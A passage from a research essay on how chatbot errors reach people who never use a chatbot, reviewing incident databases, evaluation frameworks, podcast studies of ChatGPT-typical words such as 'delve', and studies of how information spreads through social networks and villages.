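The survey figures are older and less specific. The 60% figure from the 2023 Zambian survey that Farm Radio International cites covers journalists who used any AI tool. Chatbots were among the most popular tools, along with image and video analysis and automated content generation. Live prompting in Cameroon may still be unusual, since the four-country study found little use of AI in radio.

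*Train It, Push Back, Edit* (Coats, 2026) describes a webinar that taught radio hosts and programmers in the United States how to train AI and edit its output while keeping their own voice on air. The webinar suggests demand, but it doesn't show how many hosts rely on a model for facts.

The answers presenters get from AI assistants are sometimes wrong. Farm Radio International cites a 2025 study, coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union in 18 countries outside Africa, in which 45% of answers from four popular assistants had at least one significant problem. Many of these were problems with sources, which a listener might never notice, but 20% of answers contained major inaccuracies. Newer models probably do better, but even a much lower error rate would put some errors on air if presenters asked often enough and read out the answers.

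The argument is plausible for clergy. A pastor who uses a chatbot to prepare a sermon speaks to people who trust him and seldom interrupt, and a wrong claim about a vaccine or an election could reach a whole congregation in one morning. But we lack good evidence on how often clergy take factual claims from models, as opposed to help with wording.

Similarly, Pew's figure for medical advice from chatbots does not separate people who look up symptoms for a parent or a child from people asking about themselves. One extra survey question would begin to separate them.

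### Victims in 499 reported incidents

All of this concerns the spread of information, whereas evidence about harm comes mainly from collections of reported incidents. The most relevant study, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, examined 499 incidents in which a system that produces text, images, audio or video was at fault.

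The researchers took the incidents from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, where people submit reports and reviewers check them. They left out the OECD's collection because software compiles it automatically and it defines an incident more broadly. Two of the researchers practised together on a random tenth of the incidents, then coded the rest separately and settled every disagreement by discussion. For each incident they recorded the type of output, up to two harmed groups, up to two kinds of harm, and every contributing failure.

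They sorted the victims into seven types. Three had interacted with the system directly and intentionally, and four had not.

| Type of victim | Interacted with the system? | Who this covers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual end user | Yes | Someone using the system for their own purposes |
| Organisational end user | Yes | A business, or someone acting for it |
| Developer or deployer | Yes | Those who built or adapted the system |
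| Individual beyond the end user | No | The unknowing subject of a deepfake |
| Organisation beyond the end user | No | A magazine that unknowingly receives AI-written submissions |
| Community | No | A group with a shared interest, such as visual artists |
| Society | No | A large or scattered population and its institutions |

Most incidents harmed people or organisations that had not interacted with the system. Individuals beyond the end user were the most frequent victims, followed by society, then individual users. The largest category of harm was loss of autonomy (178 cases), which includes impersonation and the loss of rights over one's own work or likeness. In all but one of these cases, the victim was an individual or organisation other than the user. Society was the victim in all but one of the 106 cases of political and economic harm. Only reputational damage tended to affect those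 who had used or built the system.

Li and colleagues conclude that people who choose to use generative AI get most of its benefits and bear little of the risk, while those who never chose it bear most of the harm. A user who gets bad answers can switch to another product, which gives the company a reason to care, but a non-user has no subscription to cancel and may have to sue. If that is right, developers will tend to neglect harm to non-users unless someone outside the company measures it, even where it is the smaller share of the total.

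They also argue that tests of what a model can do mostly address harm to the people who interact with it. To address harm to everyone else, evaluators need to study how people use the system, and even that is probably not enough.

### How much of this concerns wrong answers

The most common failure in the data was malicious use, which contributed to 198 incidents, or 40%. These were largely deepfakes. Criminals imitated company executives to steal money, and others made pornographic images of people without their knowledge or invented scenes involving politicians. The victim of a deepfake is almost by definition someone other than the user, so we should expect a collection with so many deepfakes to find most of the harm outside the conversation.

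Another 80 incidents involved undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as passing off AI-generated pictures as an artist's work or cheating in an exam. Problems with data collection contributed to 86, including companies gathering people's work or personal information without their consent. Those people may be harmed before the model produces any output. Li and colleagues' victims are therefore a wider group than non-users as defined here, who are people affected by a model's output.

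Honest mistakes were less common. False statements presented as fact contributed to 56 incidents, and 23 involved people who used AI for professional work and failed to review the result properly. Court cases often involved both. A Canadian lawyer who cited invented cases in a divorce said she had not realised that ChatGPT could make things up. Her client was a non-user who depended on her work, which makes this one of the few clear examples of the decision route in the data.

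False statements were also the failure most often associated with harm to people who had interacted with the system. Harm to everyone else came mostly from malicious or undisclosed use. The 499 incidents therefore provide little support for the claim that wrong answers to sincere questions mostly harm people other than the user.

They don't refute it either, because repeated advice is unlikely to get into an incident database. A journalist can write about a fake video of a president, but the woman who sprayed the wrong chemical on her maize doesn't know that a chatbot was involved, and the presenter may not know that her crop failed. Li and colleagues themselves warn that databases probably contain too many sensational cases and too few in which people conceal their use of AI at work.

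Both databases also define an incident as a single event, so they are likely to miss slow harms to users, such as becoming dependent on a chatbot or losing the habit of thinking for themselves. Li and colleagues accept that such harms may fall largely on users and could change the balance between users and non-users over time. The mix of reports may already be changing. Booth (2026), writing in *TIME*, says the AI Incident Database received more reports in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. Delusions brought on by chatbots, which usually affect the user, are among the types Booth lists as rising.

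The coding rules add some uncertainty. When a report left it unclear whether anyone had been harmed, the coders assumed the worst case. In one report, a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and the coders assumed that the decision was wrong and that the user suffered significant harm. That added to the count of harmed users, but the same rule could count a political deepfake that hardly anyone believed as a harm to society as a whole.

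Another coding rule more clearly biases the result towards harm to non-users. If an incident involved more than two kinds of harm, the coders kept only the two most severe, and they judged severity partly by the size of the group affected. Harm to society would therefore tend to displace harm to one user. The rule only affects incidents with at least three kinds of harm, so it is unlikely to explain the whole result.

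### An earlier study with the opposite result

Velázquez and colleagues asked much the same question in *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2024) and got the opposite answer. They used language models to classify 639 reports by what harm occurred, where it originated and who suffered it. Li and colleagues report that in the vast majority of reports, the victim was the person directly interacting with the system, and that most of the harm was not malicious.

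The 639 incidents involved AI of every kind, and Li and colleagues think this explains the difference. In support, they cite a 2024 study of speech generators by Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, which also found that most harms fell on someone other than the user. This is only modest support, because tools that imitate voices are especially useful for deceiving third parties, so the finding may reflect voice cloning more than generative AI in general.

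The methods also differed. Velázquez and colleagues used software to sort the reports, while Li and colleagues read them, and the two teams may have defined "interacting" differently. If an automated system assesses a loan applicant, for example, the applicant has interacted with it in one sense but never chose to use it. Researchers would have to apply both methods to the same incidents to find out how much of the disagreement comes from the definitions.

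A count limited to systems that produce text would be more useful for assessing chatbots than either total. Of the 499 generative AI incidents, 219 involved such systems, and text was the only kind of output for which malicious use was not the most common failure. Li and colleagues have published their coded data, so other researchers could count the victims in those 219 incidents, with and without the cases of malicious use. The result would still depend on what journalists had noticed.

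## The case for measuring whole populations

Under the third view, researchers measure a whole population, including users and non-users, before and after a model arrives, and look for a change that nothing else explains. Because this method doesn't follow individual answers, it isn't limited to what happens during a conversation, as a study of users is, or to harms that somebody noticed, as an incident database is.

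The main argument for measuring whole populations is that the chains of conversation are too numerous and too private to follow. The woman who heard the Malawian presenter may advise a neighbour, who mentions the fungicide to her brother. Nobody records these conversations, and by the second retelling nobody knows that a chatbot was involved. Asking people to remember who influenced them worked badly in Decatur. Researchers can instead ask farmers across the district what they would do about yellow streaks on maize. If the share who would spray a fungicide rises from 10% to 14%, the increase of four percentage points includes the presenter, his listener and anyone she convinced.

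However, the four-point rise also includes people who changed their minds for other reasons. Perhaps a chemical company ran an advertising campaign that year, or leaf spot really was spreading. A population measure therefore depends on a good comparison. If the share also rose by three points in a similar district where hardly any presenters use chatbots, only one point of the rise can be attributed to the chatbot.

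It also gives a net result. Farmers who heard correct advice offset those who heard bad advice, so a survey could show no change even if the chatbot harmed many people and helped as many others.

### First-order and second-order effects

*Reality Check*, a position paper by Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), argues that AI evaluation has concentrated on the effects that are easiest to test. It calls a system's immediate outputs first-order effects, the longer-term results of people using it second-order effects, and broader changes in society third-order effects. In the presenter's case, the wrong diagnosis is a first-order effect and the wasted fungicide is a second-order one. If radio stations across the country stopped consulting agronomists, that would be a third-order effect.

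Whether an effect reaches non-users is a separate question from whether it is direct or indirect. A user who gradually stops checking a chatbot's answers is experiencing an indirect effect, even if nobody else is affected. An evaluation could therefore study indirect effects thoroughly and still measure no effects on non-users.

Developers mostly rely on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks for scoring models. Schwartz and colleagues think the biggest weakness of benchmarks is that they leave out how people interpret outputs and act on them. Of the four kinds of evaluation they compare, only programme evaluation, which tests whether something works in practice, extends to third-order effects.

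The two methods that Schwartz and colleagues describe in most detail are closer to ordinary user research. In field testing, hundreds or thousands of people use a system over several days or weeks and report what they did afterwards. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make the system fail. A field test might reveal that the presenter had read an answer on air, which a transcript would not show, but it would not include his listeners. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from thousands of people doesn't automatically lead to conclusions about society.

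They also recommend consulting outsiders before an evaluation begins, and cite an Alan Turing Institute procedure that starts by identifying the groups a system is most likely to harm. Such consultation could include farmers without phones, and it would help evaluators decide what to measure. But Schwartz and colleagues say no infrastructure or research community is dedicated to taking those measurements. They propose testing hubs that would combine expertise from universities, companies and civil society.

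### Three layers of evaluation

An earlier framework from Google DeepMind is more specific about what to record. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety evaluation into three layers and uses misinformation as its worked example. The last column of the table applies the layers to the presenter.

| Layer | What evaluators examine | What they might record for misinformation | The presenter's case |
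|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model and its outputs | How often answers are false, and how believable they are | Whether the chatbot misdiagnoses streaked maize |
| Human interaction | People who use the system or are exposed to its outputs | Whether people are deceived or change their beliefs | Whether the presenter believes the diagnosis |
| Systemic impact | Society, the economy and the environment | Public trust in the media, and how much false AI-generated content is circulating | What farmers across the district believe and spray |

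The second layer includes people who are merely exposed to outputs, so an experiment that played the broadcast to volunteers would belong there. The third layer covers effects that appear only when many people use a system, or that are too small to detect in one interaction but add up across a society.

An effect can still be hard to detect when it is measured across a whole population. Suppose 5% of farmers hear a wrong answer and a fifth of them spray because of it. The share who spray would rise by one percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 11%, researchers would need about 15,000 farmers in each of two surveys. Severe harm to a small group can also barely change a national average.

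Weidinger and colleagues point to existing studies that evaluators could adapt. Allen and colleagues (2020) estimated how much of Americans' media consumption was fake news, using nationally representative samples of phone, computer and television use. The same approach could measure exposure to false AI-generated content. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2023) compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, across places with different levels of access to ChatGPT. That design is especially useful because it has a comparison group.

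However, public trust and the amount of false content measure harm only indirectly. The listener in Malawi may trust the radio as much as before, and the advice she heard would probably not appear in any count of AI-generated content. Evaluators would also have to measure outcomes such as pesticide purchases and crop losses.

Weidinger and colleagues note that researchers can measure societal harm only once a system is in wide use, which may be too late to prevent it. Trying a system in one hospital or business first gives earlier evidence, but the results may not hold elsewhere or when everyone has adopted it. Forecasts can be made even earlier, but they depend heavily on assumptions. Weidinger and colleagues reviewed the safety evaluations they knew of in October 2023 and found that most tested capabilities, while few covered human interaction or systemic impact. Google DeepMind has since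 run large experiments on human interaction, including Akbulut and colleagues' study of manipulation.

### Words typical of ChatGPT in everyday speech

The best-developed before-and-after measurement is of vocabulary. Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words, such as "delve", far more often than people do. A research team searched for these words in 824,634 English-language podcast episodes (about 737,000 hours) published between 2017 and April 2026.

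The team chose speech because a change in writing could simply mean that people were pasting ChatGPT's text. For the same reason, it tried to exclude anyone reading from a script. Software checked that each episode had at least two speakers who took turns. A second program, trained on episodes that human listeners had rated, looked for the hesitations and corrections typical of unplanned speech.

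This screening suits a study of how people talk, but it removes some of the speech that matters most for harm to non-users. A presenter reading out a chatbot's answer would probably fail the test, as would most sermons. In an earlier, exploratory collection of 771,591 episodes, only 16% of the religious ones counted as conversations, and the team dropped that category from the main study.

To find ChatGPT's typical words, the team asked three versions of the model to polish or clarify scientific abstracts written by people. It then compared how many abstracts contained each word before and after. The score for a word is the natural logarithm of an odds ratio:

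score = ln [ (g / (1 − g)) ÷ (h / (1 − h)) ]

Here *h* is the share of human-written abstracts that contain the word, and *g* is the share of ChatGPT's revisions that do. A word that appears in 1% of the originals and 10% of the revisions has odds of 1 to 99 before and 1 to 9 after, so the ratio is 11 and the score is about 2.4. "Delve" scored above 4, which means its odds were more than 50 times as high in the revisions. "Underscore", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous" also had high scores. The team used another language model to remove irrelevant matches, such as mentions of Taylor Swift.

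The next step was to estimate how often people would have said these words if ChatGPT had never existed. ChatGPT became available in most of the English-speaking world at once, so there was no untouched country to serve as a comparison. The team used other words instead, with a technique called the *synthetic control method*. For "delve", the steps were as follows:

1. Exclude words that ChatGPT clearly overuses or underuses, and the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", since people might say "delve" in place of one of those.
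2. From the remaining words, choose the 100 whose use had followed the most similar path over the six years before ChatGPT's release.
3. Combine these into a weighted average that matches the earlier path of "delve" as closely as possible.
4. Continue that average past the release date and compare it with how often people actually said "delve".

To check whether the gap could have arisen by chance, the team repeated the procedure for each of the 100 comparison words, as though ChatGPT had favoured that word. None departed from its predicted path as sharply as "delve" did, relative to the prediction's error before the release. This gives a p-value of 1 in 101, or about 0.01.

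### The size of the change

In science and technology podcasts, people said "delve" about 1.5 times as often 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release as they had before. Removing the ten shows that used the word most made almost no difference, so a few shows did not account for the increase.

Most other words changed much less. The team estimated how much faster the use of each of the 36 words in the top 1% of scores grew, relative to its comparison series, in the 18 months after the release. The average increase was about 7% a year (0.030 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). Chance alone would rarely have produced more than 3%. Of the 36 words, 28 showed an increase, but the evidence was strong for only 13. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become noticeably rarer.

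The timing also fits. The team repeated the analysis 28 times, each time treating a different earlier month as the release date, and none of those months gave as large an increase as the real date. A separate analysis of 360,445 academic talks on YouTube found similar rises for "delve" and several other words. Those talks are weaker evidence because many speakers prepare them in advance, possibly with ChatGPT's help.

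In a supporting experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "repair" rather than "fix". Afterwards they used the chatbot's words more often when describing new pictures, and only 3% had noticed anything unusual about its vocabulary. Users can therefore pick up words from a model without realising it, which makes the podcast result more believable. The experiment did not test whether users pass the words on to other people.

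### Two smaller studies

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, studied the same question using 22.1 million words from unscripted science and technology podcasts. At 150 words a minute, that is about 2,500 hours, or roughly one three-hundredth of the larger collection. They found a moderate but statistically significant increase in words associated with language models after 2022, and no consistent change in synonyms of those words.

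Anderson and colleagues used synonyms as the baseline. A change of subject should affect a word and its synonym alike, so if podcasters simply began to discuss more research, "explore" should have risen along with "delve". The German team left synonyms out because a speaker who switches to "delve" says "explore" less, which would exaggerate the gap. The two approaches gave similar answers, which is some reassurance that neither choice produced the result.

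Anderson and colleagues leave open whether exposure to AI drove the shift or the language was already changing in that direction. That caution is reasonable, because their study covers fewer words and does not formally estimate what would have happened without AI. The larger study makes natural drift less plausible, since the drift would have had to speed up just when ChatGPT appeared, and mainly in the words ChatGPT uses unusually often.

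Geng, Chen and colleagues compared more than 30,000 papers with 1,000 presentations from machine learning conferences in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*. Words typical of language models, such as "significant", became more common in both the abstracts and the talks. Machine learning researchers are among the people most likely to use language models, so this adds little evidence about people who have no contact with one.

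### What a change in vocabulary leaves open

A podcast guest who picked up "delve" from a colleague counts the same in these figures as one who picked it up from ChatGPT, so the method would detect an effect on people who had never used a model. But nobody asked the speakers whether they used ChatGPT, and every speaker behind the increase could have been a user. The increase was strongest and earliest in technology podcasts, and people who make those are more likely than most to have tried ChatGPT.

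The German team simulated how words might spread to people who don't use a model. They linked between 0.5% and 10% of 2,000 simulated speakers to a single source that never changed its preferred word, and the word also spread to speakers with no link to the source. Because the simulated speakers were designed to copy their neighbours, the result shows that words could spread this way, but not that they do among real people.

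Surveys could work better than recordings here, because a researcher can ask each person about chatbot use. If beliefs among people who said they had never used a chatbot changed more in places where many others had, that would be evidence of an indirect effect. Some respondents would answer wrongly, especially those who see AI summaries in search results without thinking of them as AI.

A change in vocabulary is not a harm either. Nobody loses money by saying "delve", and people who adopt a model's words have not necessarily adopted its mistakes. Anderson and colleagues see a parallel with the concern that models could shape moral beliefs, but it is only a parallel. People can easily repeat words without thinking, while a farmer has to decide whether to spend money on a fungicide.

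It would also be harder to build a good comparison for harm. When the German team searched for all words whose frequency had changed after ChatGPT's release, whether or not ChatGPT favoured them, the largest falls were in "pandemic", "vaccine", "corona" and "virus". "GPU" and "Python" rose with the growing interest in machine learning. A researcher who only compared the years before and after 2022 could have wrongly attributed the decline in pandemic coverage to ChatGPT. The team avoided this mistake by choosing which words to examine from the model's own writing, before looking at what people said.

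An evaluator of harm would need something equally distinctive, such as an error that a model makes often and that people seldom made before. If a chatbot made up a treatment for maize streak, researchers could track the treatment's name through a population much as they tracked "delve". A mistaken diagnosis of grey leaf spot would be a much worse marker, because farmers confused plant diseases before chatbots existed. Models also learn from human writing, so many of their errors are probably ones that people were already making.

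### Tracking changes by model version

One way to avoid being misled by trends is to study what happens when models change. Companies replace their models every few months, and a new version may favour different words. Han (2026), in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, proposes testing whether people's language follows. If a model influences speech, a large change in how often it produces a word should be followed by a change in the same direction among people, and that change should be larger where people are more exposed to the model. A slow trend in society is unlikely to produce this pattern, because it would have to shift with each new release.

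Han also writes that it would count against the idea if human usage consistently changed before the model did, or if heavily exposed groups showed no change under otherwise similar conditions. The article is theoretical and does not test the idea.

The history of "delve" is close to a test of whether people use a word less when models do. When revising scientific abstracts, GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the odds of the word by a factor of about 380. The factor was 100 for GPT-4 Turbo and 40 for GPT-4o, and GPT-5 uses the word slightly less than human authors do. People's use of it in podcasts also fell, eventually below its level before ChatGPT. But the press and social media had by then made "delve" notorious as a sign of AI writing, and speakers may have dropped it out of embarrassment. Han points out that the models' use fell at about the same time as the word became notorious, so the data cannot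 separate the two effects. A better test would use words that a new model version dropped and that the public never noticed as signs of AI writing.

The same design could work for errors. If an update stops a chatbot from mistaking streak virus for leaf spot, fungicide use on streaked maize should fall, especially in districts where presenters and farm advisers rely on that chatbot. Evaluators would have to ask the old and new versions the same questions and record the settings, as Han recommends for words.

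Errors may not fade as clearly as words, though. A farmer who learned the wrong treatment from last year's broadcast will not hear about the update and may keep spraying, so the model may have caused the errors even if they don't fall after it is updated. Attribution is also harder now than in ChatGPT's first 18 months, when one company's models dominated. Presenters now choose among several companies' chatbots, including free versions, and each has its own update schedule. Researchers would need to know which model the intermediaries in each district were using, and when it changed.

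## How far information passes from person to person

The three views differ first on how far information spreads from a user to other people. A study of users captures most of the effect of a chatbot's answer if most people keep the answer to themselves, but it misses most of the people affected if each misled user convinces two more.

Researchers have measured how far links, votes, loans, health lessons and radio propaganda spread from person to person, but they have not done this for chatbots. Some found that an item seldom gets past the first person. Others found that a message had more effect on people reached through its recipients than on the recipients themselves.

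### How researchers reconstruct a cascade

A *cascade* is the chain of people through whom one item spreads from its first source. Researchers draw it as a tree. The root is the seed, the person who adopted the item without getting it from anyone else in the data. They attach each later adopter to one earlier person, called the parent. The tree's depth is the number of steps from the seed to the most distant adopter. If the Malawian presenter convinces a listener, who convinces her neighbour, who convinces her brother, the depth is three.

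*The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (Goel, Watts and Goldstein, 2012) uses trees to map how seven online products and kinds of content spread from person to person. In three cases, the researchers could see who had recruited whom. One was a Yahoo site where people posted descriptions of kind acts. The site gave each visitor a personal link to share, so the researchers could trace newcomers back to whoever had sent them.

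In the other four cases they knew only who was connected to whom and when each person adopted, so they assumed that a person's parent was the first of their contacts to adopt. As with the doctors' prescriptions, two friends may have had the same outside source, so the figures for these four cases are more likely to overstate than understate how much adoption spread through the network.

| Product or content | What counted as adopting it | Cascades that never got past the seed | Adoptions by the seed or one step away |
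|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! Kindness | Visiting the site and posting an update | 89% | 99% |
| Zync (watching videos together) | Starting a session | 73% | 96% |
| The Secretary Game | Playing the game | 94% | 97% |
| News stories on Twitter | Posting a link | 95% | 98% |
| Videos on Twitter | Posting a link | 96% | 96% |
| Friend Sense (a Facebook app about politics) | Using the app | 84% | 94% |
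| Yahoo! Voice (paid internet calls) | Buying credit | 92% | 94% |

The average cascade contained between 1.1 and 1.4 people, including the seed, so ten seeds led to only one to four further adoptions. Goel and colleagues also checked whether a few enormous cascades accounted for most of the total, and they did not. In every case, fewer than 10% of adoptions were in cascades of more than ten people. Avian flu, by contrast, has jumped to humans many times and usually died out, yet most of the people who ever caught it may have done so in the 1918 pandemic.

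They also checked whether items with many seeds, meaning people who posted them independently, behaved differently. Of the roughly 16,000 Twitter videos and news stories with at least ten seeds, fewer than 1% got most of their adoptions from more than one step away.

A chatbot is roughly comparable to the news site here, and its users to the seeds. If the same figures applied to chatbots, ten misled users would mislead between one and four other people, and measuring only users would capture most of the effect.

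There are good reasons to doubt that they carry over. On Twitter, people counted as adopting a story only if they posted a link to it, so someone who read and believed it but posted nothing was left out. The woman who bought the fungicide would likewise be missing from the cascade unless she also told other people about it. The trees also leave out conversation. Goel and colleagues suspected that this made little difference because electronic sharing is so easy. That is reasonable for a messaging plug-in, but much less so for advice about maize in a village where few people are online.

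### Large audiences and long chains

Very popular items are so rare that even millions of adoptions may include only a handful. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, therefore collected about 1.2 billion Twitter posts from July 2011 to June 2012, which linked to 622 million different news stories, videos, pictures and petitions. This time the researchers took the parent to be the account that had posted the item most recently, among those the person followed. Many tweets credited someone by name, which helped the researchers identify the parent correctly about 95% of the time.

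The average cascade again contained only 1.3 people. The seeds and their immediate followers accounted for about 99% of adoptions. The researchers then studied only the 219,855 cascades with at least 100 adopters, roughly one in 4,000.

Depth alone is a poor description of a cascade this large. Suppose a celebrity's post goes straight to 10,000 people, and one of them starts a chain of 12. The tree is 13 steps deep, although nearly everyone in it got the post from the celebrity. The researchers instead used the average distance between every pair of people in the tree, which they call *structural virality*:

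ν = [1 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ d(i, j)

Here *n* is the number of people, *d(i, j)* is the number of steps on the shortest path between persons *i* and *j*, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different people. If one of 101 people sends an item directly to the other 100, nearly every pair is two steps apart, through the sender, and ν is 1.98. If the item instead passes along a single line of the same 101 people, ν is 34.

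For pictures and videos, the typical value stayed below 3 even in cascades of 10,000 posts or more. Most of these spread mainly because someone with a huge following posted them. Petitions were a partial exception, with values between 7 and 8, about what a tree with three or four generations of branching would have. Goel and colleagues suspect that petitions depend more on ordinary people because few very large accounts promote them. For news, the value rose from about 3 in cascades of 100 posts to nearly 8 in the largest.

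Larger cascades were hardly more "viral" than smaller ones. The correlation between size and structural virality was 0.2 for news, 0.04 for petitions and practically zero for pictures and videos. The researchers concluded that if popularity consistently depends on any one thing, it is the size of the largest single broadcast.

Long chains exist, but they are too rare to account for much of what people share. Cascades of similar size ranged from almost pure broadcasts to trees with a structural virality of 34, and an internet chain letter described in the 2012 study seems to have passed through hundreds of generations over more than ten years.

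Short chains can still reach many non-users. If a presenter reads out a chatbot's answer to 20,000 non-users, the cascade has a depth of only one. Short chains justify measuring harm to users alone if the typical user has a small audience and users with large audiences rarely pass anything on. Neither study shows whether that is true of chatbots.

### Whether large cascades need influential people

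In *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (2007), Duncan Watts and Peter Dodds used computer simulations to question the special role that the two-step flow model gives opinion leaders. Their work matters to an evaluator who might hope to study only those leaders. In their main model, each simulated person adopted an idea once a large enough share of the people who influenced them had adopted it. They compared cascades started by people in the most influential tenth with those started by average people.

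Under most of the conditions Watts and Dodds tried, influential people started only somewhat larger cascades than other people did. The size of a cascade depended more on whether there were enough easily influenced people, who would adopt an idea after one or two of their contacts had. Watts and Dodds compared this to a forest fire, whose size nobody would explain by the special qualities of the spark.

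These were simulations, and their results depend on the rules the researchers chose. They also covered only ordinary people who influence their acquaintances, not a presenter who speaks to thousands at once. But they suggest when a presenter's mistake would keep spreading after the broadcast. Farmers who have dealt with streak virus for years would probably ignore the fungicide. With a new pest, few listeners would know enough to object, and each would need little persuading.

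### Voting among friends and at home

The best-known evidence for large indirect effects comes from a Facebook experiment that Robert Bond and colleagues reported in *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (2012). On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, nearly all adult American users who logged in saw a reminder to vote, with an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked it. About 1% saw the reminder without the pictures, and another 1% saw no reminder. The researchers then checked a sample of users against public voting records.

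People who saw their friends' faces were slightly more likely to vote than people who saw nothing. The reminder without faces had no detectable effect on turnout. Bond and colleagues also found that users were more likely to vote if a close friend had received the reminder with faces. This indirect effect, added up over everyone's friends, was larger than the direct one. Nearly all of it occurred between close friends, who probably also knew each other in person.

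The total effect can be large even when the effect on each friend is tiny. Suppose a message raises the recipient's chance of voting by 4 in 1,000 and that of each of ten close friends by 1 in 1,000. Every 1,000 messages would then produce 4 extra votes from recipients and 10 from their friends. Any error in the estimated effect on each friend is also multiplied by ten. If the true effect were half the estimate, the friends would contribute 5 extra votes instead of 10.

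Almost all of those friends had also seen the reminder, so the experiment measured the additional effect of having a friend who saw it, mostly on people who were already users. A chatbot user's relative who has never opened a chatbot has had no such direct exposure.

David Nickerson's *Is Voting Contagious?* (2008) comes closer to that position. Canvassers in Denver and Minneapolis visited homes with two registered voters and encouraged whoever answered the door either to vote or to recycle. Researchers had randomly assigned each household one of the two messages. The recycling visits made the comparison fair, because both groups consisted of homes where someone had opened the door. Nickerson then looked up whether the other person in the household had voted.

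In both cities, about 60% of the increase in voting passed to the housemate who had not answered the door. At that rate, for every ten people a canvasser persuades to vote, about six housemates also vote who otherwise would not have. This rate is much higher than in the online cascades, even though each person had only one housemate to influence.

However, the housemates may have voted without changing their minds about anything. Couples often go to the polling station together, and someone whose wife is leaving to vote may just go with her. A false belief about a medicine, by contrast, would spread only if one person repeated it and another believed it. The experiments were also fairly small, so the true share could be well above or below 60%.

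### Loans, vaccinations and health lessons in villages

Village studies come closer to the conditions in which many non-users live. In *The Diffusion of Microfinance* (2013), Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues studied 43 Indian villages where a lender had just begun to offer small loans. The lender first told a few people in each village about the loans, such as teachers and shopkeepers, and relied on them to tell others. The researchers had already mapped who knew whom, and they fitted a word-of-mouth model to the pattern of borrowing.

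They estimated that borrowers were seven times as likely to pass on the news as people who knew about the loans but did not borrow. But the second group was much larger, and what its members passed on still led to about a third of the borrowing. Someone can therefore spread information without acting on it, as the presenter does if he grows no maize.

*Using Gossips to Spread Information* (2019), a later experiment by the same research group, tested who should receive the news first. The researchers told a few people in each of 521 villages in the Indian state of Haryana about monthly vaccination camps. In some villages they picked these people at random, and in others they picked those whom villagers had named as good at spreading news. The villages with nominated messengers vaccinated 22% more children each month. The choice of messenger clearly mattered more here than Watts and Dodds's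 simulations might suggest. Parents only needed to learn that a camp was coming, which they could do in one conversation.

*Induction of Social Contagion for Diverse Outcomes in Structured Experiments in Isolated Villages* (2024), by Edoardo Airoldi and Nicholas Christakis, reports an experiment in 176 Honduran villages. For 22 months, health workers taught households about the care of mothers and young children. The share of households taught varied by village, from none to all. The researchers examined 117 kinds of knowledge, attitudes and behaviour, and found that effects extended to friends of friends. Knowledge spread more easily than behaviour, and whatever was easier to adopt also spread more easily.

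A more recent analysis of the same trial, *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference* (Xu and Forastiere, 2026), found much less. It used answers to 83 health questions from 8,330 people in 110 of the villages. It estimated how much a person's score would change if health workers taught 80% of that person's direct contacts instead of 30%, with coverage in the rest of the village held constant.

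Hardly any information passed to people who had received no lessons. The estimates were small and statistically non-significant at every level of village coverage. People who had received lessons gained up to 2.7 percentage points from having more trained contacts. Xu and Forastiere suggest that the trained people already knew enough to follow what their friends were talking about. Untrained people may have found the terms unfamiliar or felt less confident about joining in.

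The untrained villagers are the closest equivalent to non-users, so this result is evidence against large indirect effects. The evidence on friends of friends is more puzzling. Where few people in the rest of the village had received lessons, training 80% rather than 30% of a person's friends of friends raised the score by about 2 points for untrained people and 2.7 for trained ones. Both gains shrank as more of the rest of the village received lessons, and the gain for untrained people fell to about zero.

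It is odd that a friend's friend would have more influence than a friend, because the information presumably passes through the friend. Xu and Forastiere propose, but did not test, that the friend drops the less important details and passes on a clearer version. If the friend is also untrained, this explanation conflicts with their other result, that untrained people seemed to learn little from trained contacts. The estimates were also generally least precise at low coverage, so part of the pattern may be due to chance.

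Both analyses of Honduras may be right. Airoldi and Christakis looked at many outcomes separately, while Xu and Forastiere combined all 83 answers into one score. Suppose five of the facts were easy to repeat and each reached one in five untrained people, while the rest reached nobody. The average score would rise by only 1.2 percentage points, which would be hard to distinguish from zero. Those five facts could still be the important ones for an evaluator of harm, because a wrong dose that spreads through a village matters even if villagers' general knowledge stays the same.

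### Hate radio in Rwanda

The most serious evidence concerns the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, when the radio station RTLM urged listeners to attack the Tutsi minority. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could receive the station with similar villages where hills blocked the signal. He used later prosecutions to measure participation in the violence.

Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly a tenth of the violence, to the broadcasts. Violence by organised militias also rose in villages close to others with good reception. By his estimate, these spillovers caused more of the militia violence than direct exposure to the station did.

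Nobody recorded what people in one village told people in the next. Militias might have recruited in neighbouring villages, or people there might have joined because they saw others join, even if they never heard what the station had broadcast. The study therefore shows that a broadcast can affect people who could not receive it, but not that the broadcast's claims spread by word of mouth.

RTLM also set out to incite killing, in a country where the authorities were organising it. A presenter's honest mistake about maize has neither that intent nor official backing, so the size of RTLM's effect doesn't indicate how much harm a chatbot's errors would do. The method is more useful, because a study that treated every village without reception as unaffected would have underestimated the station's effect, and a study that treated everyone without a chatbot as unaffected would underestimate the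 chatbot's effect in the same way.

### Why the results differ

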